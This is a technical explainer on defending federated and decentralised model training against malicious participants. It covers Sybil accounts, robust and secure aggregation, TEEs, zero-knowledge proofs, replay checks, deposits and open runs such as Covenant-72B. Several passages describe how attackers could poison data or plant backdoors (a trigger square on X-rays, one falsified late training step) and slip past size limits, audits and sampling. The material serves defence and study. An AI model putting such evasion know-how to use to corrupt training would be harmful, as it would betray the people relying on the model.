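For hospitals and banks, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts and professionally run computer systems. They found that poisoned data from individual customers or patients had no effect in such groups, even with plain averaging. But if one of ten hospitals itself cheats, the attackers' share is 10%, which is no longer small. Safety then depends on legal liability deterring every member and on each member keeping intruders out. Relying on this may be reasonable for ten institutions that know one another.

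A project open to anyone has no contract with its participants, and it doesn't have a billion honest users to outnumber attackers. In a run the size of Covenant-72B, with about 24 submissions per round, six additional malicious participants would make up 20% of the total, and 25 would be a majority. They might not need the required GPUs, because they would only have to submit numbers plausible enough to pass the validator's checks.

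### One attacker with many identities

Every guarantee for robust aggregation depends on $f$, the number of malicious participants, and the aggregator can only count accounts. In a Sybil attack, one party registers many times. If there are $n_h$ honest participants, an attacker who wants a share $q$ of all accounts needs

$$k = \frac{q}{1-q}\,n_h$$

With 1,000 honest participants, an attacker needs 250 fake accounts to make up a fifth of the total and just over 1,000 for a majority. If accounts are free, the attacker can create enough of them to break an assumption such as "fewer than half are malicious". If each one costs $25, reaching a fifth costs $6,250. The cost grows with the number of honest participants, so small open projects are the easiest to take over.

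Some defences look for accounts that behave alike. FoolsGold compares the direction of participants' updates over many rounds and gives less weight to those that are too similar, assuming that honest participants have more varied data. This can also penalise honest participants, such as two hospitals with similar patients. In Mouri's tests, FoolsGold did badly against a few attackers, better against more, and worse again as their share rose further. When 20% of participants were malicious, the XFED attack reduced FoolsGold's accuracy by 36 points on digits and 54 on photographs.

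The alternative is to make accounts scarce before training starts. Verified identity does this best when the participants are institutions. The hospitals can check one another's licences, allow one account each, and expel or sue a member that cheats. But someone has to decide who may join, and anonymous volunteers cannot take part. An attacker can still get in with a stolen or bought identity.

Deposits let people stay anonymous. If each account requires a $500 deposit, an attacker who wants 250 accounts needs $125,000. This requirement excludes honest people without spare money, while a rich attacker can still buy as many accounts as it wants. The attacker risks losing the money only if someone can prove misconduct, which is difficult when a malicious update looks like an honest one. An undetected attacker eventually gets the deposit back, so the attack may cost little more than the lost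 interest.

Hardware identity counts each genuine chip once. A phone maker can attest that an account belongs to a real device, which blocks cheap software emulators. People with older or unsupported hardware can't join, and the manufacturer gains influence over who can. One owner can still buy many chips. An attacker with a stolen signing key can also make ordinary computers pass as protected machines, as the attacks on trusted execution environments show. Allowing only one account per chip would contain that fraud but also exclude honest customers who share a server.

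Quotas limit a group's total influence, however many accounts it has. A project could make all accounts from one company, cloud provider or network share a single vote. This places little burden on honest newcomers, but hundreds of volunteers on a university network would together have no more say than one person elsewhere. Quotas also depend on assigning accounts to the right group. An attacker with infected phones in thousands of homes would look like thousands of separate groups, so quotas work best when the project has already verified who its participants are.

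## Combining the three in federated learning

A robust rule has to compare the hospitals' updates, but those updates can reveal patient data. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the aggregator, which then can't compare them. Several ways around this conflict exist, and they differ in what the aggregator learns and whom the hospitals have to trust.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

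Secure aggregation usually hides each update behind random numbers, called masks, that cancel when the aggregator adds everything up and leave only the sum. Each pair of hospitals $i$ and $j$ agrees on a secret mask $s_{ij}$. Hospital $i$ then sends

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j<i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j>i} s_{ij} \pmod q$$

One hospital in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it. Suppose three hospitals hold the values 3, 5 and 4 for one weight, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Hospitals 1 and 2 share the mask 27, hospitals 1 and 3 share 61, and hospitals 2 and 3 share 48. They send:

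- Hospital 1: $3 - 27 - 61 = -85$, or 15
- Hospital 2: $5 + 27 - 48 = -16$, or 84
- Hospital 3: $4 + 61 + 48 = 113$, or 13

Each number looks random on its own, but they add up to 112, or 12, which is the sum of 3, 5 and 4. For a real model, each pair agrees on a short seed and expands it into a mask for every weight.

If hospital 3 goes offline before sending its number, the masks it shares with the others no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each hospital splits its seeds into pieces and gives them to the others, so that they can help the aggregator reconstruct its masks if it drops out. But hospital 3's update may only be late, and an aggregator that already has its masks could then read the update. Each hospital therefore adds one more mask of its own. The others release pieces of that mask if the hospital's update arrived, or pieces of its shared seeds if it didn't, but never both.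 *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) warns that everyone must agree on who dropped out, because otherwise even honest participants could reveal too much.

The sum can also reveal an individual update. If nine of the ten hospitals pool their updates, they can subtract them from the sum and recover the tenth hospital's update. Bell and colleagues put the minimum number of participants for acceptable privacy and accuracy at between 100 and 10,000, depending on the application.

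Masks also hide the values attackers send. If a hospital enters 91 instead of 1, the masked number it sends still looks random. The aggregator can't take a median, because it would have to sort the original values and it has only their sum, which is enough only for a plain average.

### Proving that an update is small

A median depends on everyone's values, so no hospital can prove its own part of one. But a hospital can prove without help that its update is no longer than some limit $\tau$. ACORN adds such proofs to secure aggregation:

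1. Each participant commits to its update and to its total mask.
2. It sends the masked update with zero-knowledge proofs that the message contains the committed update and mask, that every entry is in the allowed range, and that the update is within the size limit.
3. The server checks the proofs, adds the masked updates and recovers the sum of the masks with the participants' help.
4. The participants jointly prove that their committed masks add up to that sum.

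Without step 4, hospital 3 in the example above could prove that its update is 4 but add 40 to its mask. The total would then be 52 instead of 12, as if its update had been 44. Proving that each mask is correct would mean proving how the participant expanded its seeds, which takes a lot of computation, so ACORN checks only the total.

The basic version, ACORN-detect, keeps updates hidden even if the server cheats and colludes with a limited share of participants. It stops the round if any check fails. The proof in step 4 covers everyone at once, so the server may not be able to identify who caused the failure, and one malicious hospital could block every round. ACORN-robust can identify and exclude cheats, partly by making both participants in a pair commit to the mask they share. However, its security proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, and the number of message rounds grows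 with the number of participants. *Armadillo*, a later system with similar protections, needs only a constant number of rounds.

The proofs add little data. With 1,000 participants and 262,144 entries per update, each participant sends and receives about 705 KB without protection, 1,030 KB with an earlier masking protocol and 1,032 KB with ACORN-detect. RoFL, an older system that commits to every entry separately, needs more than 51 MB. ACORN commits to the whole update in 256 bits and tests all the entries together using random combinations of them.

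### What a size limit still allows

If $f$ of $n$ participants are malicious, their updates can move the average by at most

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in M} x_i\Big\| \le \frac{f}{n}\,\tau$$

where $M$ is the set of malicious participants. Five attackers among 100 participants can therefore shift the average by up to $0.05\tau$ in one round. If they push in the same direction every time, the total reaches $5\tau$ after 100 rounds.

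Early in training, honest updates usually outweigh this push. Suppose the 95 honest participants all send updates of length $0.2\tau$ in the same direction. They contribute $0.19\tau$ to the average, so the attackers can slow training but not reverse it. Later, when honest updates have shrunk to $0.04\tau$, they contribute only $0.038\tau$, and the average moves in the attackers' direction.

As the model gets worse on honest participants' data, their updates counteract the damage more strongly, so attackers who want to lower its overall accuracy probably won't achieve the full $5\tau$. But those updates counteract only changes that affect how the model performs on the participants' own data. If no honest participant has an image that triggers a backdoor, the attackers' changes towards that backdoor can accumulate.

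Bell and colleagues review studies that found size limits work well against attackers who greatly enlarge their updates, but not against persistent attacks that target rare inputs. One attacker among the ten hospitals could still shift the average by $0.1\tau$ per round.

### Running the robust rule on secret shares

Krum selects an update close to its nearest neighbours, and needs only the distances between updates to do so. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, calculate those distances without revealing the updates.

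They use secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are together. Suppose one hospital has the value 4 and another has 9. Each hides its value in a line with a random slope, such as $4+3x$ and $9+5x$, and gives hospital $k$ the height of its line at $x=k$. A single share reveals nothing about the value, because the slope could be anything. Each hospital then subtracts one share from the other and squares the result, which gives a point on the curve

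$$\big((9+5x)-(4+3x)\big)^2 = (5+2x)^2 = 25 + 20x + 4x^2$$

Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 get 49, 81 and 121. Three points determine a quadratic, so the aggregator can work out that the constant term is 25, the squared distance between 4 and 9. The aggregator never sees either number. In the full protocol, the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, and the hospitals add random terms so that the aggregator learns nothing from the other coefficients.

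The aggregator uses the distances to find each update's nearest neighbours. The protocol then averages those neighbours, as in nearest-neighbour mixing, and applies Krum or Multi-Krum to the mixtures. The hospitals don't learn whose updates were in each mixture. Mixing also helps privacy, because Krum alone outputs one participant's update, which would reveal it to the aggregator.

The aggregator still learns every distance between updates and between mixtures, as well as the final result. If it knew that one hospital's value was 4, a squared distance of 25 would tell it that the other's was 9 or −1. The protocol therefore assumes that the aggregator does not collude with any participant. If $b$ participants are malicious and up to $z$ pool their information to spy on others, it also requires

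$$n > \max\{3b,\; 2(z+b)\}$$

Ten hospitals could tolerate three malicious members if no more than one spied, or two malicious members and two spies.

Each participant's communication grows with the model's size times the square of the number of participants, so with ten hospitals it is on the order of 100 times the size of a plain update. Egger and Bitar reduce this by having participants estimate the gradient from how the model's error changes when they adjust the weights in random directions, which lets participants send far fewer numbers than the model has weights.

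### Letting protected hardware see the updates

The hospitals could instead encrypt their updates for a TEE, which would decrypt them and run any robust aggregation rule the hospitals choose. Akram, Gritti and colleagues, in *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning*, built such an aggregator on the Secret Network blockchain, which uses Intel's SGX enclaves. They trained a model to predict irregular heartbeats from the records of 2,126 patients, divided among ten participants. With three malicious participants, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median each took 100 to 120 milliseconds per round.

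They also compared their system with SABLE, which uses homomorphic encryption to compute the trimmed mean of encrypted updates without decrypting them. For a digit-recognition model with 79,510 weights and 15 participants, the TEE took 3 seconds and SABLE about 17 minutes.

Getting that speed requires trusting the hardware. Anyone with the master key that researchers extracted from Secret Network could have read the updates. If the hospitals' aggregator failed in the same way, its operator could also falsely claim to have applied the robust rule.

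Blockchain fees add another limit. The tenth update costs ten times as much as the first, and the first ten together cost 55 times as much as the first. The network rejects transactions with excessive fees, so Akram and colleagues could not yet use their system for large datasets. A TEE on the research institute's rented server would avoid the fees, but the hospitals would then depend on one operator.

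### Proving that the aggregator added correctly

In *zkFL*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), the aggregator is the prover. For each weight, participant $i$ sends its value $w_i$, a random number $s_i$ and a signed commitment $g^{w_i}h^{s_i}$, where $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying the commitments adds the hidden values:

$$\prod_i g^{w_i}h^{s_i} = g^{\sum w_i}\,h^{\sum s_i}$$

The aggregator proves that it knows the values behind the signed commitments and that they add up to the published total. If it drops, changes or invents an update, it can't produce a valid proof.

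The aggregator sees every update in readable form, so zkFL hides them only from outside verifiers, such as the machines that maintain a blockchain. zkFL also doesn't protect against malicious participants. If a malicious hospital sends 91, the aggregator proves only that it included the 91 correctly. A proof for a median would also have to cover the sorting.

The hospitals may not need a proof that takes so much computation. They already receive the total $\sum w_i$, so the aggregator could also reveal $\sum s_i$ and let them check the equation themselves. The proof is more useful for a regulator who is not allowed to see the model.

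| Approach | What the aggregator learns | Protection against bad updates | What participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size proofs on masked updates | the sum | a size limit | the cryptography, and that enough participants are honest |
| Robust rule on secret shares | the result and all distances | Krum or Multi-Krum | that the aggregator doesn't collude with participants |
| Robust rule in a TEE | only the result, if the TEE is secure | any robust rule | the chip and its maker |
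| Proof of a correct sum | every update | none | the aggregator with their data, and one another's updates |

### Seven claims about a training round

Rizzini and colleagues reviewed 13 systems that use zero-knowledge proofs or TEEs to make federated learning verifiable. They distinguish four claims that such systems can verify about participants and three about the aggregator.

| Claim | Meaning for the hospitals | Systems that address it |
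|---|---|---|
| Data binding | the hospital used the dataset it registered | 2 |
| Correct local training | the update comes from the agreed training program and the current model | 6 |
| Admissible update | the update meets agreed conditions, such as a size limit | 5 |
| Uniqueness | the evidence belongs to this round | 1 |
| Correct admission | the aggregator accepted exactly the updates that passed the checks | 2 |
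| Correct aggregation | the new model follows from the accepted updates | 10 |
| Non-equivocation | the aggregator can't secretly give different hospitals different models | 3 |

Many of these claims are weak on their own. Without data binding, a hospital could prove that it trained correctly on images it had invented. An update can be admissible even if the hospital did no training and submitted random numbers. An aggregator could exclude one hospital and still prove that it averaged the other nine correctly.

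Some of the least common claims are among the easiest to support. Uniqueness requires little more than including the round number in the evidence, and the aggregator can support non-equivocation by publishing a hash of each new model in a shared log. Correct aggregation gets more attention, probably because addition is much easier to prove than training.

### Recording every step of training

ExclaveFL has the broadest coverage of the 13. Rizzini and colleagues list it under its earlier name, VerifiableFL. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) addresses two weaknesses of ordinary attestation. Attestation doesn't cover what a program does after loading, and a hospital that extracts the key for an attested connection can send any update and still appear to be running the approved program.

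Their alternative, the exclave, protects a program from tampering but doesn't hide its data from the machine's operator. Only the signing key has to stay secret, and a separate security processor holds it.

Each training step produces a signed record with hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. Hospital 3's record for round 12 would include the hashes of the current model, its registered X-rays and its update. The aggregator's record should list the same update among its inputs. An auditor connects the records into a graph and looks for gaps. A link is missing if the institute drops hospital 3's update, and the dataset's hash changes if the hospital changes its dataset between rounds.

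This exposes cheating but doesn't prevent it, because the auditor examines the records afterwards. Checking 100 participants over 1,000 rounds takes 19 seconds and 162 MB of records.

The full design needs changes to AMD's proprietary firmware. The prototype instead keeps the signing key in software on the main processor, where side channels might expose it. Exclaves also rely on AMD's table of memory owners, which the Mior attack corrupted on a real server. The operator can read what an exclave processes, so participants have to protect their updates in another way. In the tests, they added random noise to their updates before sending them.

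### What these systems cost per round

The figures below come from different hardware and cover different claims.

| System | Model and participants | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACORN | ResNet-20 for small photographs, 500 participants | laptop processor | 76 seconds per participant per round |
| ACORN | text model, 500 participants | laptop processor | 226 seconds per participant per round |
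| zkFL | ResNet-50 for small photographs, 32 participants | one T4 GPU | 55 minutes per round to prove, 27 minutes to check |
| ExclaveFL | GPT-2, 4 participants | one H100 GPU per participant | ten rounds take 11,897 seconds instead of 10,721 |

At this speed, zkFL's proofs for 100 rounds would take almost four days, and they would cover only the addition. The participants' commitments add 10 to 20 minutes for a model with 11 million weights and 25 to 45 minutes for one with 21 million.

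ACORN's figures are for models smaller than ResNet-50, which has 23.5 million weights. ACORN can prove in under 80 seconds that each of 250,000 entries is within a limit. If the time grew in proportion, each hospital would need about two hours per round for ResNet-50.

ExclaveFL's overhead of 11% is much lower. Rizzini and colleagues list 866 seconds per round as the time ExclaveFL takes to produce evidence that GPT-2 was trained correctly, but that appears to be the training time. Guo and colleagues measured 8,659 seconds for ten rounds of training with ExclaveFL and 8,387 seconds without it, a difference of about 27 seconds per round. More than half of the total overhead came from coordinating the protected machines and moving data between them.

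Zero-knowledge proofs of local training are still impractical for the hospitals. Federated systems have used them only for tiny models, such as a network that classifies iris flowers. Kaizen needed 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model. At that rate, a hospital with 5,000 X-rays in batches of 50 would need 25 hours to prove one pass through its data.

### The ten hospitals, layer by layer

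The hospitals could combine the cheaper parts of these designs:

1. They check one another's licences and register one signing key each. This keeps out fake hospitals, which the later checks could not recognise.
2. Each hospital commits to its X-rays before training. It then can't choose new poison after seeing how the model develops. An attested program can also count the images, so a hospital with 5,000 can't simply report 50,000, though it could add copies.
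3. Each hospital trains in an attested environment, which signs a record of the round number, current model, dataset and update. This prevents handwritten updates, skipped training and the reuse of old updates.
4. The hospital encrypts its update for the institute's attested aggregator, so that the institute's staff and the cloud company can't read it.
5. The aggregator checks the records and applies a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of any malicious update that passed. It signs a record of the updates it used, so the institute can't secretly leave out a hospital or change the rule.
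6. The aggregator publishes a hash of the new model, and the hospitals compare it with the model they received. This exposes an institute that sends one hospital a specially designed model to extract private data from its next update.

This design relies mainly on TEEs. If a hospital breaks its own TEE, it can again fabricate its update, but the trimmed mean still limits the damage. Breaking the aggregator's TEE is worse, because the institute could then read the updates and forge evidence that it had applied the aggregation rule.

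The hospitals could replace the TEE in steps 4 and 5 with ACORN. Their privacy would no longer depend on a chip, but they would have to replace the trimmed mean with a size limit. ACORN makes sense if they trust one another more than they trust the institute. If they are more worried about a dishonest hospital, the TEE is probably the better choice.

### Correct training on false data

A malicious hospital can pass the checks in steps 1 to 4 without forging anything. The evidence about its training establishes that

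$$u = \mathrm{Train}(w, D) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Commit}(D) = C$$

where $u$ is its update, $w$ is the current model, $D$ is its dataset and $C$ is the commitment it registered. Both equations can be true even if the labels in $D$ are false.

Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, which is the probability of pneumonia the model gives to any X-ray with a certain shadow. The label $y$ is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy. If the error is $(w-y)^2/2$, the gradient is $w-y$. Each hospital has 2,500 X-rays with the shadow, all from patients with pneumonia, and $w$ is currently 0.5. An honest hospital's average gradient is −0.5, so training raises $w$.

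The malicious hospital labels 2,000 of these X-rays as healthy before it commits to them. Its average gradient is then

$$\frac{500 \cdot (-0.5) + 2000 \cdot 0.5}{2500} = 0.3$$

Its update lowers $w$, although the training program ran as agreed. The false update is smaller than the honest one, so any size limit that allows the honest update also allows the false one.

A robust rule helps in this case because the other nine hospitals disagree with the malicious one. With plain averaging, $w$ settles at 0.92, but with a median or trimmed mean it reaches the correct value of 1.

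Backdoors are harder to stop. Suppose the malicious hospital adds a small bright square to some of its X-rays and labels them healthy. No other hospital has such images, so the other nine gradients are zero for any weight that responds only to the square. Plain averaging reduces the malicious update to a tenth of its size, but the other hospitals' updates don't reverse it, so the model still learns the false rule, though more slowly. A median would block the change, but it would also block honest updates about a disease that only one hospital sees. In a real network, weights that respond to the square usually also respond to ordinary features, which makes the malicious change harder to isolate.

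Guo and colleagues do not try to detect data poisoned before training, but their system, ExclaveFL, can show that a participant ran an agreed filter. In their test, a filter for abusive text took 257 seconds per participant. A normal-looking X-ray with the wrong label would be hard for an automatic filter to catch.

The hospitals could let an independent radiologist inspect a random sample of each committed dataset. The commitment prevents a hospital from correcting its labels after learning which images the radiologist will see. If 2,000 of 5,000 labels are false, a sample of ten misses all of them about 0.6% of the time. If 50 images carry the backdoor, a sample of ten misses them about 90% of the time, and the radiologist would need to inspect about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. Checking labels would not be enough, because an attacker could put the square only on X-rays of healthy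 patients that are correctly labelled "healthy".

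## Checking work done on strangers' GPUs

An open network needs checks that need little computation and still work when the machine's owner is the attacker. Generating a zero-knowledge proof takes dozens of times as long as running the model, and an owner with $1,000 of equipment can defeat a TEE. Open networks therefore mostly have other machines repeat some of the work, or test whether each contribution improved the model.

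### Running the job twice

Suppose the research institute pays two strangers to train the same model, with the same starting weights and data. If their results match, it accepts them. If they differ, the institute has to find out who is wrong without repeating the whole training run. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a way to do this, which they developed at Gensyn, a company that builds a network for machine learning on other people's hardware. In a run of 10,000 steps, it could go like this:

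1. Each stranger saves a checkpoint, the weights and the optimiser's running averages, every 500 steps and sends the institute its hash. Suppose the hashes agree at step 6,000 but differ at step 6,500.
2. Both strangers rerun those 500 steps and hash every 25th step. They then rerun the 25 steps in which the first difference appeared and hash each one. They turn out to disagree first at step 6,238.
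3. They divide that step into single operations, such as one matrix product, and hash the inputs and outputs of each. The institute, as referee, finds the first operation on which the two records differ.
4. If the strangers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the agreed model. If they disagree about an input, that input came from a checkpoint or an earlier operation on which they had agreed, so a hash settles the matter. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee repeats the operation.

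Each stranger reruns 525 steps, about 5% of the job. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power that running the model takes. With 100 checkpoints instead of 20, each stranger would rerun about 1% of the job, but the checkpoints for an 8-billion-weight model would take terabytes of storage rather than hundreds of gigabytes.

The institute gets the correct result if the referee and at least one provider are honest. If both providers cheat in the same way, their results match and no dispute starts. This could happen if one person registers as both. If an attacker owns 20% of a network's machines and the institute picks two at random, the attacker owns both about 4% of the time. With three providers, the chance that the attacker owns all of them falls to 0.8%, but the training costs 50% more and another stranger sees the data.

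### Why both machines must agree to the last bit

Verde compares hashes, so two honest providers must get exactly the same numbers. Ordinary GPU software does not ensure this, because the order of additions varies between GPUs. If one provider used an A100 and the other an RTX 3090, their hashes would soon differ, and the referee could blame an honest provider.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms. Gensyn's RepOps library adds up those terms in the same order on every machine, while still letting the GPU calculate many entries at once.

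This makes the GPU less efficient. When Arun and colleagues trained a Llama model with a billion weights, RepOps took 67% longer than standard software on an A100 and 374% longer on an older T4. Two providers running RepOps would therefore use about 3.3 to 9.5 times as much GPU time as one provider running standard software.

That overhead is still far smaller than a zero-knowledge proof's, but the RepOps library supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider. Large models usually train on many GPUs with shorter numbers, which are faster to compute with, so the overhead for such a model would be higher even if RepOps could handle it.

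### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

A check that tolerates small rounding differences doesn't need special arithmetic. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for language models whose weights the verifier also has. The provider records a fingerprint of the activations, which are the intermediate values inside the network. The verifier then reruns the model and checks whether its own activations are close enough.

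The fingerprint uses only the 128 largest values in the final layer, because rounding affects large values less. In a test with 2,000 prompts, the exponent (the part of a stored number that gives its rough size) matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

To save space, the provider stores a polynomial that passes through these values instead of listing them with their positions. If the two largest values were 20 at position 3 and 48 at position 7, the line $7x - 1$ would pass through both, and the provider would store only the 7 and the −1. With 128 values, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The modulus takes two more bytes, so the fingerprint is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the size of the full activations.

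The verifier processes the finished reply in one pass, as DeepProve does, so checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating. It then compares its own largest values with the polynomial. With the usual 16-bit format, up to 38 of the 128 exponents may differ, and the differences between mantissas must stay below set limits.

In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion weights, this method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. These results are experimental, and the method offers no guarantee comparable to cryptographic soundness. It would miss a change to the weights that moved the activations by less than the tolerance. The customer also needs an honest verifier, but not an honest provider.

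A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the agreed model wrote the reply. A provider could have a small model write it and then run the agreed model over the finished text once, which takes little compute and gives the right fingerprint. So the verifier also has to check that the agreed model would plausibly have chosen those tokens.

### Replaying parts of a training run

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a tolerance to check training. The provider saves its state at regular intervals and publishes a hash that fixes all the saved states. A random draw selects some of the intervals only after the hash is published. A committee reruns each selected interval from its saved starting point, then compares the gradient at the weights it reached with the gradient at the weights the provider claimed.

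The committee needs to know how much honest machines differ. Su and colleagues measured this on ten types of GPU and multiplied the differences by three to set the limits. They compare the whole distribution of differences, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights.

The tests covered fine-tuning of language and image models with up to 4 billion weights. They included five kinds of cheating, such as skipping data and sending outdated updates. The most sophisticated attacker knew the limits and tried to change particular answers without exceeding them. None of the attacks succeeded, though attacks on the optimiser's saved averages were out of scope. The checks added 14.3% to the computation.

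The result depends on an honest majority of the committee, a stronger assumption than Verde's, which requires only one honest provider. Su and colleagues aim to catch only cheating that is visible in the gradients.

### Scoring each update by its effect

Gauntlet doesn't check whether a participant followed the agreed program. It pays for updates that make the model better. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, designed it for Templar, a training project on the Bittensor blockchain. A validator applies a small step of a participant's update $\Delta$ to the current weights $w$ and measures how much the error falls on some data $D$:

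$$\text{score}(\Delta, D) = L(w, D) - L(w - \beta\Delta, D)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error and $\beta$ sets the size of the step. The validator evaluates only a few participants per round, and scores from different rounds aren't comparable. It therefore ranks the participants it tested and uses the ranking to update each one's long-term rating, much as chess ratings are updated after individual games.

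Participants can see one another's updates, so one might copy an update instead of computing its own. To prevent this, the validator assigns each participant its own data and scores each update on both that data and random data. An honest update should reduce the error more on the data it was trained on. If the error falls by 0.005 on the assigned data and 0.003 on random data, the participant gets credit. A copied update has no such advantage on average, so the copier's credit stays close to zero.

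The validator also runs quick checks on many more participants, such as whether an update arrived on time and whether the sender's model is up to date. Each failure reduces the participant's credit by a quarter, so five in a row leave less than 24% of it. Payments grow with the square of the final score, so a participant with twice the score gets four times the money. This gives an owner of ten GPUs a reason to register once rather than ten times. The payment rule doesn't discourage a saboteur who doesn't care about the money.

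Gauntlet therefore offers evidence that an update was useful on the sampled data, but it needs an honest validator. In the original system, the validator with the largest deposit chose whose updates to include. Like FLTrust, which compares updates with one the server computes from its own data, Gauntlet can in principle work even if most participants are malicious.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may miss some malicious behaviour and that a single bad update can do harm before the sender's rating falls, so they also rescale the updates. The score doesn't reveal a backdoor unless the validator's data contain the trigger.

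### How many random checks are enough

Repeating every step would at least double the cost, so networks check a random sample. If a fraction $q$ of the steps is false, the probability that $k$ random checks find at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If 1% of steps are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding one. If one step in a million is false, the same 300 checks have a 0.03% chance, and a 95% chance would take about three million checks.

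Sampling works well against lazy providers, because faking a single step saves them little. To save a tenth of the cost, a provider must fake about a tenth of the steps, and checking 30 randomly chosen steps would catch that 96% of the time.

A malicious provider may need to falsify only one step. It could replace the model with a backdoored one at step 99,999 of 100,000, then continue as agreed. An auditor who picks steps at random would have to repeat 95,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the false one. Checking longer intervals doesn't help, because an auditor who replays 10% of the run still has only a 10% chance of including that step.

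The auditor could first check the steps where the weights changed most. Proof-of-Learning, an earlier method, does roughly this, but Arun and colleagues point out that researchers have since demonstrated many practical attacks on it.

### How large a deposit has to be

Networks can make providers put down a deposit and take it if a check fails. Su and colleagues work out how large it has to be. Suppose a job pays $R$ and costs an honest provider $C$. Cheating saves $c$ and is worth an extra $V$ to the provider if it succeeds. If the audit catches the cheat with probability $p$, the provider loses the payment and a deposit $S$. The expected profits are

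$$\text{honest: } R - C \qquad \text{cheating: } (1-p)(R+V) - (C-c) - pS$$

Honest work pays better if

$$S > \frac{c + (1-p)V}{p} - R$$

If the provider only wants to save money, $V$ is zero and the condition is easy to meet. Suppose a job pays $1,000 and costs $800, and the provider fakes 1% of the steps to save $8. A single random check has a 1% chance of catching this, so the provider's expected loss of payment is $10, which is more than it saves. No deposit is necessary if the institute pays only after the check. If it pays in advance and can't get the money back, the deposit has to be over $800.

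Suppose a backdoor is worth $1 million to the provider and requires one false step in a million. With 300 checks, the chance $p$ of catching it is 0.03%, so the deposit would have to be about $3.3 billion. Su and colleagues also allow for honest providers failing an audit because of rounding differences, and suggest 0.5% as a cautious estimate of how often this happens. At that rate, an honest provider would expect to lose about $17 million of the deposit per job, so nobody would accept the work.

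The formula also assumes that every provider wants to maximise its profit. A government or a competitor might be willing to lose its deposit to plant a backdoor in a widely used model.

### What the largest open runs checked

Several groups have used such methods to train language models with strangers' hardware.

| Run | Weights | Who could take part | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templar (2025) | 1.2 billion | anyone | Gauntlet, and updates rescaled to equal length |
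| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | anyone, to generate answers for training | TOPLOC, and checks on sampling and data |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | anyone with at least eight high-end GPUs | Gauntlet, and updates rescaled by their median size |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | anyone whose machine passed the entry tests | tests of hardware and software, signed credentials, monitoring |

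None of these checks is a zero-knowledge proof or a TEE attestation, and none of the runs combined updates with a rule such as Krum or the trimmed mean. Covenant's rescaling resembles a size limit. The run took a plain average of roughly 17 updates, so each had about 6% of the influence.

Prime Intellect, the start-up that made INTELLECT-2, had already trained a 10-billion-weight model in a distributed way (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 409*). It trained INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from those that score well. Strangers' machines generated the answers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) explains that validators could check random batches of answers instead of all of them. The machines did not know which batches validators would check, and they received rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones.

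Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2, released in 2023, scored 65.6% after training on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B's score is good evidence that no participant ruined the model, but not that nobody planted a backdoor. Lidin and colleagues compare the model with two others trained over the internet, INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion weights and Consilience with 40 billion, which accepted only approved participants. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes Consilience as a test of whether training at this scale over the internet was possible. The group then moved on to several new models in parallel.

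Pluralis-8B, the run that split its model into seven stages, relied more on a central gatekeeper. The gatekeeper tested each machine's memory and connection and checked that it ran an unmodified copy of the software. It then issued a signed credential that other participants could verify without contacting the gatekeeper. Credentials expired quickly, so the operator could exclude a bad participant by not renewing its credential. Avraham and colleagues let contributors work only on the middle stages and ran the first and last on their own cloud machines.

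Such entry tests show little about what a machine does later, because its owner can change the software after admission unless protected hardware attests to it. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes ways to verify machines during training runs split into stages. It focuses on participants who disrupt training and treats backdoors as a separate threat.

These runs are small by the standards of leading laboratories. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI found that the largest models from Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous had used about a thousandth of the computation of leading centralised ones. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, Covenant-72B took about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a twentieth of the threshold for extra rules in the EU's AI Act. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026)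 described plans in April for a model about 14 times as large on the same network. At that size, a validator would need far more hardware to test even one update.

### An enclave that checks the GPU beside it

Some designs combine these checks with TEEs. Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proposed in 2018, lets a small enclave on the CPU outsource matrix products to an unprotected GPU. The enclave verifies the results with Freivalds' check, which takes less computation than redoing the products, and calculates functions such as ReLU itself.

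The enclave can also hide the input from the GPU. Suppose a weight is 7, the input is 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. In advance, the enclave picks a random mask, say 20, and computes $7 \cdot 20 = 140$, which is 39 modulo 101. It sends the GPU $4 + 20 = 24$ instead of 4. The GPU returns $7 \cdot 24 = 168$, which is 67. The enclave subtracts 39 and gets 28, the product of 7 and 4. It needs a new mask for every input, because the GPU could work out the difference between two inputs that shared a mask.

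In Tramèr and Boneh's tests on real hardware, Slalom ran image classifiers 6 to 20 times faster than the enclave alone when it only verified the results, and 4 to 11 times faster when it also hid the inputs.

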